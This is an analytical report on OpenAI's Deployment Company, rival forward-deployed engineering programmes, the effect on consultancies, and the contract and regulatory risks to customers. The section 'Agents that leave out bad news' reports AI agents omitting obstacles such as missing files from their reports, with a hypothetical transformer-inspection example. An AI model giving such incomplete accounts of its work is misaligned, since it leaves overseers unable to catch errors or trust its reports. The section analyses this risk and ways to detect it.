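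The Deployment Company can't have contributed much, because on 31 July, a month into the quarter, it was still choosing its first customers. Even if it signed several in August, its engineers would have spent most of September on diagnosis and data access, well before any finished system was generating a large model bill. Northslope's engineers had even less time to contribute.

OpenAI's in-house group is a more plausible cause, because some of its projects were old enough to have spread through large companies by the summer. Suppose OpenAI's enterprise revenue was $2 billion in the second quarter, a figure chosen only to show the scale. Doubling it would have added $2 billion in three months, or about $14 million for each of the group's roughly 140 members. A few of the largest projects might bring in that much, but the average project surely doesn't.

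Most of the growth therefore probably came from customers who never worked with one of these engineers. In March, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was putting new emphasis on its coding business and on Codex, its coding agent. Software developers can start using Codex within minutes, and an agent that works for hours uses a model far more than a chatbot does. OpenAI also released new models over the summer. Any of these could have increased revenue faster than a project that takes six months to reach production.

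OpenAI could settle much of this with numbers it already has. It could compare how much model use grew at customers with embedded engineers and at similar customers without them, starting from before the engineers arrived. The comparison would have to account for OpenAI sending its engineers to the customers it expects to grow. If more suitable companies ask for engineers than the Deployment Company can serve, a better test would be to choose some of them at random and see how much more they spend than the rest a year later.

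## Who else is selling this work, and what does it mean for consultancies?

A company that can't get engineers from the Deployment Company has plenty of other options. Between April and July 2026, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all announced large programmes that put engineers inside customers' businesses.

| Programme | Who runs it | Announced in 2026 | Money | Staff | Intended customers |
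| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Deployment Company | OpenAI, with outside investors | 11 May | More than $4 billion | About 250 from Tomoro and Northslope, plus other hires | Organisations with complex problems, long-standing OpenAI customers first |
| Ode | A standalone firm founded by Anthropic and private-equity firms | 4 May | $1.5 billion (press reports) | About 100 engineers | Mid-sized companies |
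| Frontier Company | Microsoft | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Microsoft's business customers worldwide |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | Amazon | 30 June | $1 billion | "Thousands" | Banks, governments and regulated industries in particular |
| Partner fund | Google | 22 April | $750 million | Not disclosed | Clients of consultancies and integrators |

Ode is the most similar to the Deployment Company. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a firm whose engineers work alongside Anthropic's own, for customers such as community banks and regional health systems. The paper doesn't give Anthropic's ownership share. The firm had no public name until 15 July, when Hellman & Friedman (2026), a founding investor, introduced it as Ode.

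The $1.5 billion figure comes from the press and appears in neither announcement, and it isn't clear what it measures. The Barron's article that Mint carried calls it funding, while The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* calls Ode a $1.5 billion venture, which could mean either funding or a valuation.

Barron's also wrongly says that Anthropic announced its venture soon after OpenAI did. Anthropic announced it a week earlier. The error may have arisen because the name Ode came later. The announcement dates don't show who had the idea first, though, because OpenAI's plan had been in the news since March.

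Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a small firm of AI engineers acquired in May. Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months, and The Next Web reports that Fractional ended the partnership when the deal closed. Ode still uses competitors' models where Claude, Anthropic's model, doesn't suit the job. The end of that partnership is the closest precedent for what may happen to Northslope's Google practice. In April, Google Cloud (2026) named Northslope among the firms that would get credits, training and customer referrals for building such practices. Google has little reason to continue that support once OpenAI controls the firm.

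### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft describes the Frontier Company as a $2.5 billion investment that will embed 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" with customers. *Microsoft is deploying 6,000 engineers for customers to accelerate AI adoption* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that existing employees fill most of the posts. *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the 'Frontier Company'* (Foley, 2026) reports that the unit isn't a separate company, that it looks like a makeover of Microsoft's consulting and cloud-architecture groups, and that its 6,000 people include salespeople.

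It is also unclear whether the $2.5 billion is new money. If each person costs $300,000 a year, as in the earlier estimate for the Deployment Company, 6,000 people would cost $1.8 billion a year and the budget would last about 17 months. Microsoft was already paying most of them, so the increase in spending could be small.

Amazon's $1 billion also pays for more than engineers. It covers credits, marketing funds and money for partners, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Each customer gets five or six engineers, who work in cycles of about 45 days, Quartz (2026) reports. Amazon says its method cuts deployments "from months to days", but the National Football League, its main example, describes launching in weeks. That is still fast, though a product for football fans faces far fewer checks than a bank's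 credit-risk tool.

These two competitors could make it hard for the Deployment Company to charge much for its engineers. Lane Shelton of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft told Foley that "free deployment is the customer acquisition cost" for Microsoft, which earns the money back when customers use its cloud services. OpenAI similarly hopes to earn money when customers use its models, but Microsoft can also charge for storage, databases and security. If Microsoft's engineers cost the customer little or nothing, few customers will pay $400,000 a year for one of the Deployment Company's unless that engineer is clearly better. OpenAI could still earn something when Microsoft wins a customer, because Microsoft offers OpenAI's models along with others.

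Google has mostly chosen to work through consultancies. Its $750 million fund helps them train staff and build AI agents, and Google will spend the money over 12 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Sets Up $750 Million Fund for Consultants to Adopt AI* (2026). Google also places its own FDEs alongside the consultancies' teams. This approach gives Google less control over customers than OpenAI wants, but lets it reach many more of them. Its integrator partners already have more than 330,000 people trained on Google's AI.

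### How many engineers do the labs have?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many FDEs it has. Barron's based its November estimate of 800 for the two together on LinkedIn profiles and the firms they had recently acquired.

Published figures for the main groups provide a rough check. OpenAI's in-house group (about 140 people), Tomoro (150), Northslope (100) and Ode (100) add up to 490, which leaves 310 for Anthropic's own engineers and everyone hired since. This seems plausible, since Barron's found that both labs had a record number of openings for forward-deployed engineers in November.

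The estimate could still be wrong by a hundred or more in either direction. A LinkedIn search by job title misses people who have no profile or an outdated one, and people who do the same work under another title. Anthropic calls its FDE service "Applied AI", according to 赵, and some of Tomoro's staff are "Deployment Specialists". Engineers from acquired firms could be counted twice if they have already changed their employer on LinkedIn, which would make the total too high. Northslope's staff don't belong in the total if that deal hasn't closed.

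### Why buy a team instead of hiring one?

Even 800 is a small number of people to serve the customers of two of the largest AI companies, and hiring more is difficult. TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (2026) cites the labour-market firm Lightcast, which counted about 1,200 American job adverts for FDEs in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that growth presumably comes from renaming existing jobs. But the recruiting firm Christian & Timbers estimates that the country has only about 17,000 FDEs, so in those nine months employers advertised more than two jobs for every five people already doing the work.

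The best FDEs are especially scarce. The recruiter Christian & Timbers counts only about 2,000 as top-tier and puts their total pay at $586,000 to $1.45 million a year, more than half of it in shares and bonuses, according to *Companies Are Paying Up to $1.45 Million for This In-Demand Job* (Shibu, 2026). But recruiters benefit from making talent sound rare and expensive. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) gives pay of about $188,000, which is close to the median used earlier and a better guide to what an ordinary FDE earns.

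Buying Northslope would bring in about 100 people at once, equal to more than two-thirds of the roughly 138 that OpenAI's in-house group added between 2025 and August 2026. The new engineers would also come with managers, some reusable code, Palantir training and experience of working together. A company hiring one person at a time would have to assemble all this itself while competing with Palantir, the consultancies and the other labs for each recruit.

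Training FDEs is the main alternative, but it is slower. Mint's *No FDEs on the market?* reports that Indian IT companies including HCLTech and Coforge have opened academies because FDEs are too scarce and costly to hire. The data company Snowflake is moving people over from other divisions.

Other companies will still compete for these engineers after the purchase. If the recruiter's figures are even roughly right, Northslope's best people could earn several times the median elsewhere, and the Deployment Company will have to pay them accordingly. It would then be paying twice for the same skill, once to Northslope's owners and again in salaries and shares. That can still be worthwhile if the alternative is turning customers away for a year.

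### The consultancies' double position

Three consultancies, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, have invested in the Deployment Company, which does work that they also sell. (Bain & Company is separate from Bain Capital, the private-equity firm that co-leads the investment.) Axios offered a generous interpretation, that the consultancies will learn about OpenAI's plans and can tell their clients, and a cynical one, that OpenAI has persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement.

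The investment looks less strange given the consultancies' arrangements with other AI suppliers. All three have engineers in the first classes of an academy that Anthropic opened in October. McKinsey gets early access to Google's models, and Google is placing engineers with Capgemini. Their clients use models from several suppliers, so the consultancies want ties with all of them. Customers also hedge. Morgan Stanley's assistant for financial advisers is one of OpenAI's showpieces, but the bank also has engineers at Anthropic's academy.

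The labs are also spending money on consultancies. In June, OpenAI (2026) committed $150 million to a partner network and said it aimed to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) commits $100 million to training 10,000 FDEs by the end of 2027. (This is separate from the $100 million for Anthropic's wider partner network, which Outlook Business' *Anthropic Invests $100Mn in Claude Partner Network as SaaSpocalypse Fears Grip IT* covered in the spring.)

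The two programmes train people to very different levels. Even if OpenAI spent the whole $150 million on training, it would come to $500 per consultant, enough for an online course and an exam. Anthropic's $100 million comes to $10,000 per engineer, or about three weeks of a typical FDE's pay. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers* describes a programme modelled on medical training. It starts with several days in person and a practical exam. Each engineer then leads a real project at their own company for 12 weeks, with support from Anthropic's engineers, before a final assessment. The first graduates are due in early 2027, so Anthropic has about a year to reach 10,000. Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* that about 4,000 people have completed an earlier, less demanding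 course.

If Anthropic succeeds, it will have trained more than twelve times as many FDEs as the two labs employ now, most of them working for consultancies and customers. A lab would be unlikely to do this if it planned to take over the consultancies' business, but it might if it wanted them to do the expensive labour while it earned money from the models. OpenAI's network trains its partners and rewards them partly for sales performance, so it also serves as a sales force.

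### Displacing consultancies or depending on them?

Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that Anthropic's venture competes directly with the world's largest consulting firms. The overlap looks smaller in Anthropic's own description, in which integrators lead the work for the largest enterprises and the new firm serves mid-sized companies that lack the staff to do it themselves. A community bank, for example, was unlikely to hire McKinsey anyway. But nothing public prevents Ode from taking bigger customers later, and the Deployment Company has set itself no such limit. OpenAI wants its engineers to redesign critical workflows with a customer's leaders, which is close to how consultancies describe their own work.

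The opposing argument is that the labs can build the software but can't change the organisation around it. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, said that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic lack direct access to boards and top executives and can't discuss a business's transformation in depth, 赵 reports. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks to boards about AI. Vikas Taneja, who runs partnerships at the consultancy BCG, said consultants' main strength is change management, or getting people to accept and adopt new ways of working.

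OpenAI's reply is easy to believe but doesn't fully answer Gartner. Most boards would meet with OpenAI, but far fewer would ask it which departments to merge, and because it sells models, it isn't an obvious source of neutral advice. OpenAI's choice of investors is a stronger answer. A private-equity firm normally appoints much of the board of a company it owns, so the Deployment Company can reach those boards through its investors, without a consultancy's help.

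BCG's argument has held up better in practice, though BCG, as a partner in OpenAI's network, has an interest in making it. At Morgan Stanley, earning the advisers' trust took far longer than building the assistant. Some of that work was testing, which FDEs do well. But if a new system means 2,000 people need different jobs, someone has to plan the retraining and negotiate with managers who stand to lose staff. The labs don't have enough people to do this at many large companies at once.

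Some customers may do the work themselves. Target, Barclays and American Express have advertised for their own FDEs, and Jeff Christian, the head of Christian & Timbers, says every company now thinks it has to do this itself. His recruiting firm could benefit from filling those jobs. Still, a bank with good engineers of its own has less reason to hire Accenture or the Deployment Company.

### What Accenture's results show

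Accenture is the most useful consultancy to examine because it is large and, unlike private firms such as McKinsey and Bain, publishes detailed results. Its shares fell in June, when it lowered its forecast for annual revenue growth to 3–4%. By the end of September they were down about a third since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *ACN Stock Jumps After Accenture Posts Record $84.5B Annual Bookings*.

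Accenture's results then beat expectations. Accenture (2026) reported revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to 31 August, up 5% in local currency, with 7% growth in the last quarter. International Business Times Australia's *Accenture Stock Soars 22% as Earnings Beat* reported that the shares were up more than 22% on the morning of 1 October. They closed up 15.8%, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*, which left them roughly a fifth below where they had started the year.

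So the labs had done Accenture no visible harm by August, but their new ventures had only just started. The labs' engineers are also too few to noticeably affect Accenture's revenue. If all 800 were fully booked at $400,000 a year each, and Accenture would otherwise have won every one of those contracts, it would have lost $320 million, or 0.4% of its revenue.

Investors were mostly worried that AI would do work Accenture bills by the hour. Accenture's results are more informative about this, and they are mixed. NDTV Profit's *Accenture Q4 Results* reports that consulting revenue grew as fast as the rest of the business for the first time in 16 quarters, but that Accenture signed only about as much new consulting work as it billed. Accenture forecasts growth of 3% to 6% next year, including 2 to 2.5 points from acquisitions, which leaves about 0.5% to 4% from the existing business. Weakness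 in the Middle East, which has nothing to do with AI labs, is costing it around $1 billion a year.

Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, calls AI a "tailwind" and says more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the firm during the year (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). Outsiders can't check how much that work is worth because Accenture stopped reporting its AI bookings separately after the first quarter. The firm says this is because AI is now part of larger projects, which is reasonable, but those bookings would have been the best test of Sweet's claim.

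Accenture is also buying companies, on a larger scale than OpenAI. It spent about $4.9 billion on 17 acquisitions in the year, more than the Deployment Company is known to have raised in total. It also has around 110,000 AI and data staff. Few are forward-deployed engineers in Palantir's sense, but Accenture can retrain some and send them to its existing customers.

Junior consultants may have more to fear than their employers. Five large consulting firms advertised 1,404 FDE openings in the year to May, while their job postings overall fell by about 24%, according to figures from the data firm Draup cited by The Free Press Journal. A consultancy could keep its revenue while employing fewer report writers and more software engineers.

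Smaller firms are also more exposed than Accenture. Foley expects Microsoft's new unit to be bad for partners other than the few big integrators Microsoft named, since Microsoft could now serve their customers directly. Some specialists have responded by selling. Tomoro, Fractional AI and Northslope agreed to deals between May and July. Independent specialists can still offer to compare the labs' models without working for any lab.

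## What does a customer risk when the maker of the model builds its systems?

A company that hires the Deployment Company gives up that kind of independence, because the engineers work for a business that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI earns more when the customer uses its models more. They may still be the best people for the job, since few outsiders know the models as well or can get a fault in them fixed. But their employer's interests affect how easily the customer can leave, what the engineers advise it to build, where the customer's know-how ends up and who pays when a system fails.

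### Changing to another company's model

Lock-in means that a customer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. Emma Rowand of Activant Capital thinks the labs want lock-in. "The land is operational dependency", she told Barron's, in the article that Mint carried.

Some parts of an AI system are much harder to move than others:

| Part of the system | What it takes to use another company's model |
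| --- | --- |
| Connections to the customer's data | Little, if the customer owns the code |
| The call to the model | Usually a small change to the code |
| Test cases with correct answers | Almost nothing, because the same cases work for any model |
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) | Retesting all of them and rewriting the ones that fail |
| Tools that an agent uses | Little if they follow an open standard, a rebuild if they run on OpenAI's own servers |
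| A model that OpenAI trained further on the customer's examples | Training a new one |
| Staff habits | Weeks or months of learning where the new model makes mistakes |

Suppose a customer spends $600,000 a year on OpenAI's models, and a competitor's model would do the same work for $360,000. Adapting the system would take two engineers three months, which costs $150,000 if each earns $300,000 a year. Having experts check 500 test answers would add $12,500, and security review and retraining another $50,000. The switch would pay for itself in about 11 months. But if the customer doesn't own the code or the tests and has to spend $900,000 rebuilding the system, the switch would take almost four years to pay for itself, and few managers would make it.

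Ownership therefore matters more than the prompts do, and OpenAI's standard terms leave it partly open. Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI gives customers ownership of whatever the models produce, but the agreement doesn't mention code that engineers write on site. (A newer version took effect in January 2026. A version for US government buyers, approved that April, keeps most of the same clauses, so the changes were probably modest.)

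OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter about software that customers install on their own systems under licence from OpenAI. The customer may not modify the software, may use it only with OpenAI's services and must delete it when the agreement ends. It is unclear whether these terms cover the reusable components that the Deployment Company's engineers bring. If they do, a customer that left OpenAI would lose part of its production system.

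Two other clauses could discourage a customer from using several companies' models. The 2025 agreement bars customers from using the models' output to develop AI that competes with OpenAI's products, except in-house models that sort or classify data. L3Harris adapted open models to its own data, but a company that wanted to train an open model on three years of answers from an OpenAI system would need legal advice first. The service terms also protect customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless they combined that output with another company's products. Read literally, this exception removes the protection when an OpenAI competitor's model checks the drafts, even though that is the safer way to use a checking agent.

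OpenAI has not said whether the Deployment Company would install a competitor's model if it suited the job better. Its launch announcement describes engineers connecting "OpenAI models" to a customer's data and tools, but does not rule out other models. Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Enterprise AI Deployment Venture* (2026) reports that the systems will run "exclusively" on OpenAI's models, and a customer should assume this is right unless its contract says otherwise. Northslope's existing applications are a partial exception, because Palantir's platforms let customers choose the model, though those customers then depend on Palantir.

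Lock-in does less harm when prices are falling as fast as OpenAI's did this autumn, because even a customer that can't leave pays less for the same work. Customers also have to retest their systems whenever OpenAI retires a model, so they already do some of the work that switching to another supplier would require.

The danger is greater if the labs compete less on price, or if OpenAI falls behind at the customer's task. Under the 2025 agreement, changes to list prices take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, the customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to leave. Neither period is long enough to move a system that took six months to build.

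### Diagnosing the problem and selling the cure

The Deployment Company's engineers first work out where AI could help and then build the systems. An insurer might take 12 days to settle a claim, seven of them spent waiting for a second signature that serves no purpose. Dropping the signature would save seven days at no cost. An AI system that reads the claim files might save two days, and the insurer would pay fees for it and then pay for models for years. A good engineer may well suggest dropping the signature, but the Deployment Company earns nothing extra from that advice.

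Consultancies have the same problem when they recommend a project they also hope to carry out. But they usually have less at stake in the choice of model, since they can earn their fee whichever one the customer picks.

The Deployment Company has a strong reason to build something that works. If it charges less for its engineers than they cost, as in the earlier example, OpenAI gets the money back only if the customer's staff keep using the system. But this arrangement doesn't reward the company for finding the cheapest way to solve the customer's problem.

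The private-equity investors have a different conflict, because they own some of the 2,000-plus businesses that the Deployment Company hopes to serve. Tech Times reports that the investors agreed to offer their companies as customers. OpenAI's announcement mentions no such commitment.

An investor would gain little by making its companies overpay. Suppose one fund owns 80% of a manufacturer and 3% of the Deployment Company. If the manufacturer overpays the Deployment Company by $1 million, the fund loses $800,000 through its stake in the manufacturer and gains at most $30,000 through its stake in the Deployment Company. The reported guaranteed return makes the gain even smaller, because the fund would receive its minimum return anyway.

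The conflict is more serious if the two stakes belong to different funds with different backers, because the private-equity firm could then favour one group at the other's expense. The manufacturer's minority shareholders would also lose money and get nothing in return. Mild pressure is probably more common than either of these harms. A chief executive whose owner has put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Deployment Company may find it awkward to hire someone else.

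Luke Morison of Canaccord Genuity told Barron's that backers who double as customers give the labs "a built-in pipeline and proving ground". Later customers could benefit too, because the engineers will have made some of their early mistakes at the backers' companies. But a sale to an investor's company is weaker evidence that the work is worth its price, so a prospective customer should ask for references from companies with no financial tie to the Deployment Company.

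### What the engineers learn and where it goes

Axios listed intellectual property and security among the worries that could slow companies' use of AI. Engineers on site make both harder to manage because they have access to far more information than the model does. They may need passwords, system settings and live records. They also hear in meetings which suppliers are unreliable and which product is about to fail.

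OpenAI's promise about training is fairly clear. The company says that by default it does not train its models on business customers' data, which it defines as the inputs and outputs of its business products (OpenAI, 2026). Under the 2025 agreement, it may not use those inputs and outputs to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Breaking the promise would put most of OpenAI's business revenue at risk, so there is little reason to expect a deliberate breach.

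Information an engineer hears in a meeting, which is neither an input nor an output, would often count as confidential. OpenAI may use confidential information only for its work under the agreement, but it may use "feedback" about its services without restriction. Suppose a hospital pharmacist tells an engineer that the model misreads doses because the hospital records them in an unusual way. This is both feedback about the model and a fact about the hospital, and the agreement doesn't settle which rule applies.

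Two other details favour OpenAI. It may share confidential information with affiliates that need it, which would include the Deployment Company. The 2025 agreement also omits confidentiality from its list of clauses that continue after the agreement ends, although the US government version includes it. Trade-secret law would still protect many customers, but a clear contract is easier to enforce.

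The Deployment Company is also supposed to carry lessons from one customer to the next, as the in-house group did after its work for Klarna. At its launch, OpenAI said it would "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* that the engineers bring lessons back to OpenAI's product and research teams.

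Much of this is harmless, and customers gain from it. 赵 reports that BBVA's López recalled OpenAI's staff telling the bank "this is how you build this kind of solution". The staff presumably knew this from building similar things before. But a bank loses an advantage if the signs it uses to spot a failing borrower reach a competitor. The hardest case is a design that a customer found only after months of failed attempts, because the engineer will remember it and it may be too general to count as a secret.

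OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) give some idea of the safeguards OpenAI considers reasonable. Subcontractors must keep a customer's data inside systems the customer manages unless the customer approves a transfer in writing. Subcontractors' staff need OpenAI's permission to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time. The staffing rules contain no similar limit on working for two competing customers, so they give customers less protection from competitors than they give OpenAI. They also apply only to subcontractors, not to OpenAI's own engineers.

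### Who answers for a failure?

Northslope works in healthcare and energy, where mistakes can injure people. OpenAI's service terms exclude using its services to diagnose or treat any health condition. An application could probably find patients who missed a cancer screening without breaking those terms, but it could not decide whether a scan shows a tumour. Northslope hasn't said which of these its cancer products do, or whose models they use.

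Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but not that they will meet the customer's needs or give accurate answers. Its liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If a power company pays $600,000 a year and a bad answer causes $10 million of damage, this limit would let it recover at most 6% of its loss. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over the customer's application, and the agreement makes no exception for applications that the Deployment Company's engineers helped to build.

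The engineering work has its own contract. OpenAI's job advert for a Professional Services Commercial Lead describes statements of work that set out the deliverables, acceptance criteria, fees and procedure for changes. A loss can fall outside both contracts. In the case of the valve factory's misread delivery date, the model's contract doesn't guarantee a correct reading, and the engineering contract covers the error only if someone thought to require a check on dates.

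The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider and its deployer. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage the risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs.

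Under the EU AI Act, a customer can be both the provider and the deployer of a system. If a bank commissions a tool from the Deployment Company and puts it into use under the bank's name, the bank is probably the provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code. If the Deployment Company sells the bank a finished system under its own name, the Deployment Company is the provider, unless the bank later modifies the system substantially. In both cases, OpenAI is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model, a role with separate duties that don't include checking whether the bank's tool treats borrowers fairly.

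The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as judging creditworthiness or running safety functions in the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. Until then, a hospital still has to comply with medical-device law and can face negligence claims.

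The Act largely exempts systems already in use on those dates until someone significantly changes their design. It isn't clear whether replacing the model would count as such a change. A cautious legal department might keep an old model rather than risk losing the exemption, which would be another source of lock-in.

### Agents that leave out bad news

OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. Supervision is harder when an agent's report is incomplete. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

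A power company might ask an agent to list every transformer overdue for inspection when the file for one of its 12 regions is missing. The agent could list the overdue transformers in the other 11 without mentioning the gap. A manager who checked every line would find no mistakes and approve the list, so nobody would inspect the transformers in the twelfth region.

Human approval fails here because the manager can check only what is on the list. A few lines of ordinary code that count the regions would catch the problem. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Good forward deployed engineers would write similar instructions for a customer's agents and add cases with missing files to the test set. The customer may well be safer from this risk with OpenAI's engineers than without them.

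### Terms worth asking for

A customer would naturally negotiate stronger terms in the statement of work, and the job advert mentions working with lawyers on non-standard terms. OpenAI does sometimes agree to more, as in the US government version, which also bars it from using a customer's content "for commercial advantage" without consent. Few customers have as much bargaining power as the government, but a large bank that OpenAI wants to showcase as a customer has some.

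| Risk | Terms to ask for | What they can't fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock-in | Ownership of the code, prompts and test sets, and the right to change models | The work of adapting and retesting the system |
| Partial advice | An independent review of the diagnosis, and a trial of at least one competitor's model on the same tests | The seller's interest in a larger project |
| Loss of know-how | A list of what engineers may not reuse, a waiting period before they work for a competitor, and confidentiality that outlasts the contract | What the engineers remember |
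| Failures | A higher liability limit, audit logs and human approval of consequential actions | Legal duties that a contract can't transfer |

Ownership clauses need an exception for tools the engineers brought with them, because no supplier will give those away. Redress Compliance's *What a Consulting Engagement Review Entails* has sample wording that gives the customer ownership of everything made during the project and a permanent licence to use any older tools built into it. Redress Compliance sells contract advice, but the wording is sensible. A customer of the Deployment Company would also need the wording to override the service terms on deleting licensed software.

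A right to change models is of little use if nobody has tried it. Running the test set on a competitor's model once a year would cost little and show how hard it would be to switch. It would also help the customer negotiate prices.

The audit logs should record which documents the model received, which version of the model ran, every step that failed and who approved the result. They should also record what the engineers do. OpenAI requires subcontractors to log what their staff do with special access rights, keep the logs for at least a year and provide them to OpenAI on request. The customer should ask for the same access to the engineers' logs.

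The contract should list the actions that need human approval, such as payments above a certain amount, changes to a patient's care or switching off power equipment. The list should be short. If a manager sees 200 proposals a day and one in 500 is wrong, an error turns up every two and a half days on average, and most people would soon start approving proposals without reading them. The customer can check for this by occasionally adding a proposal it knows to be wrong.
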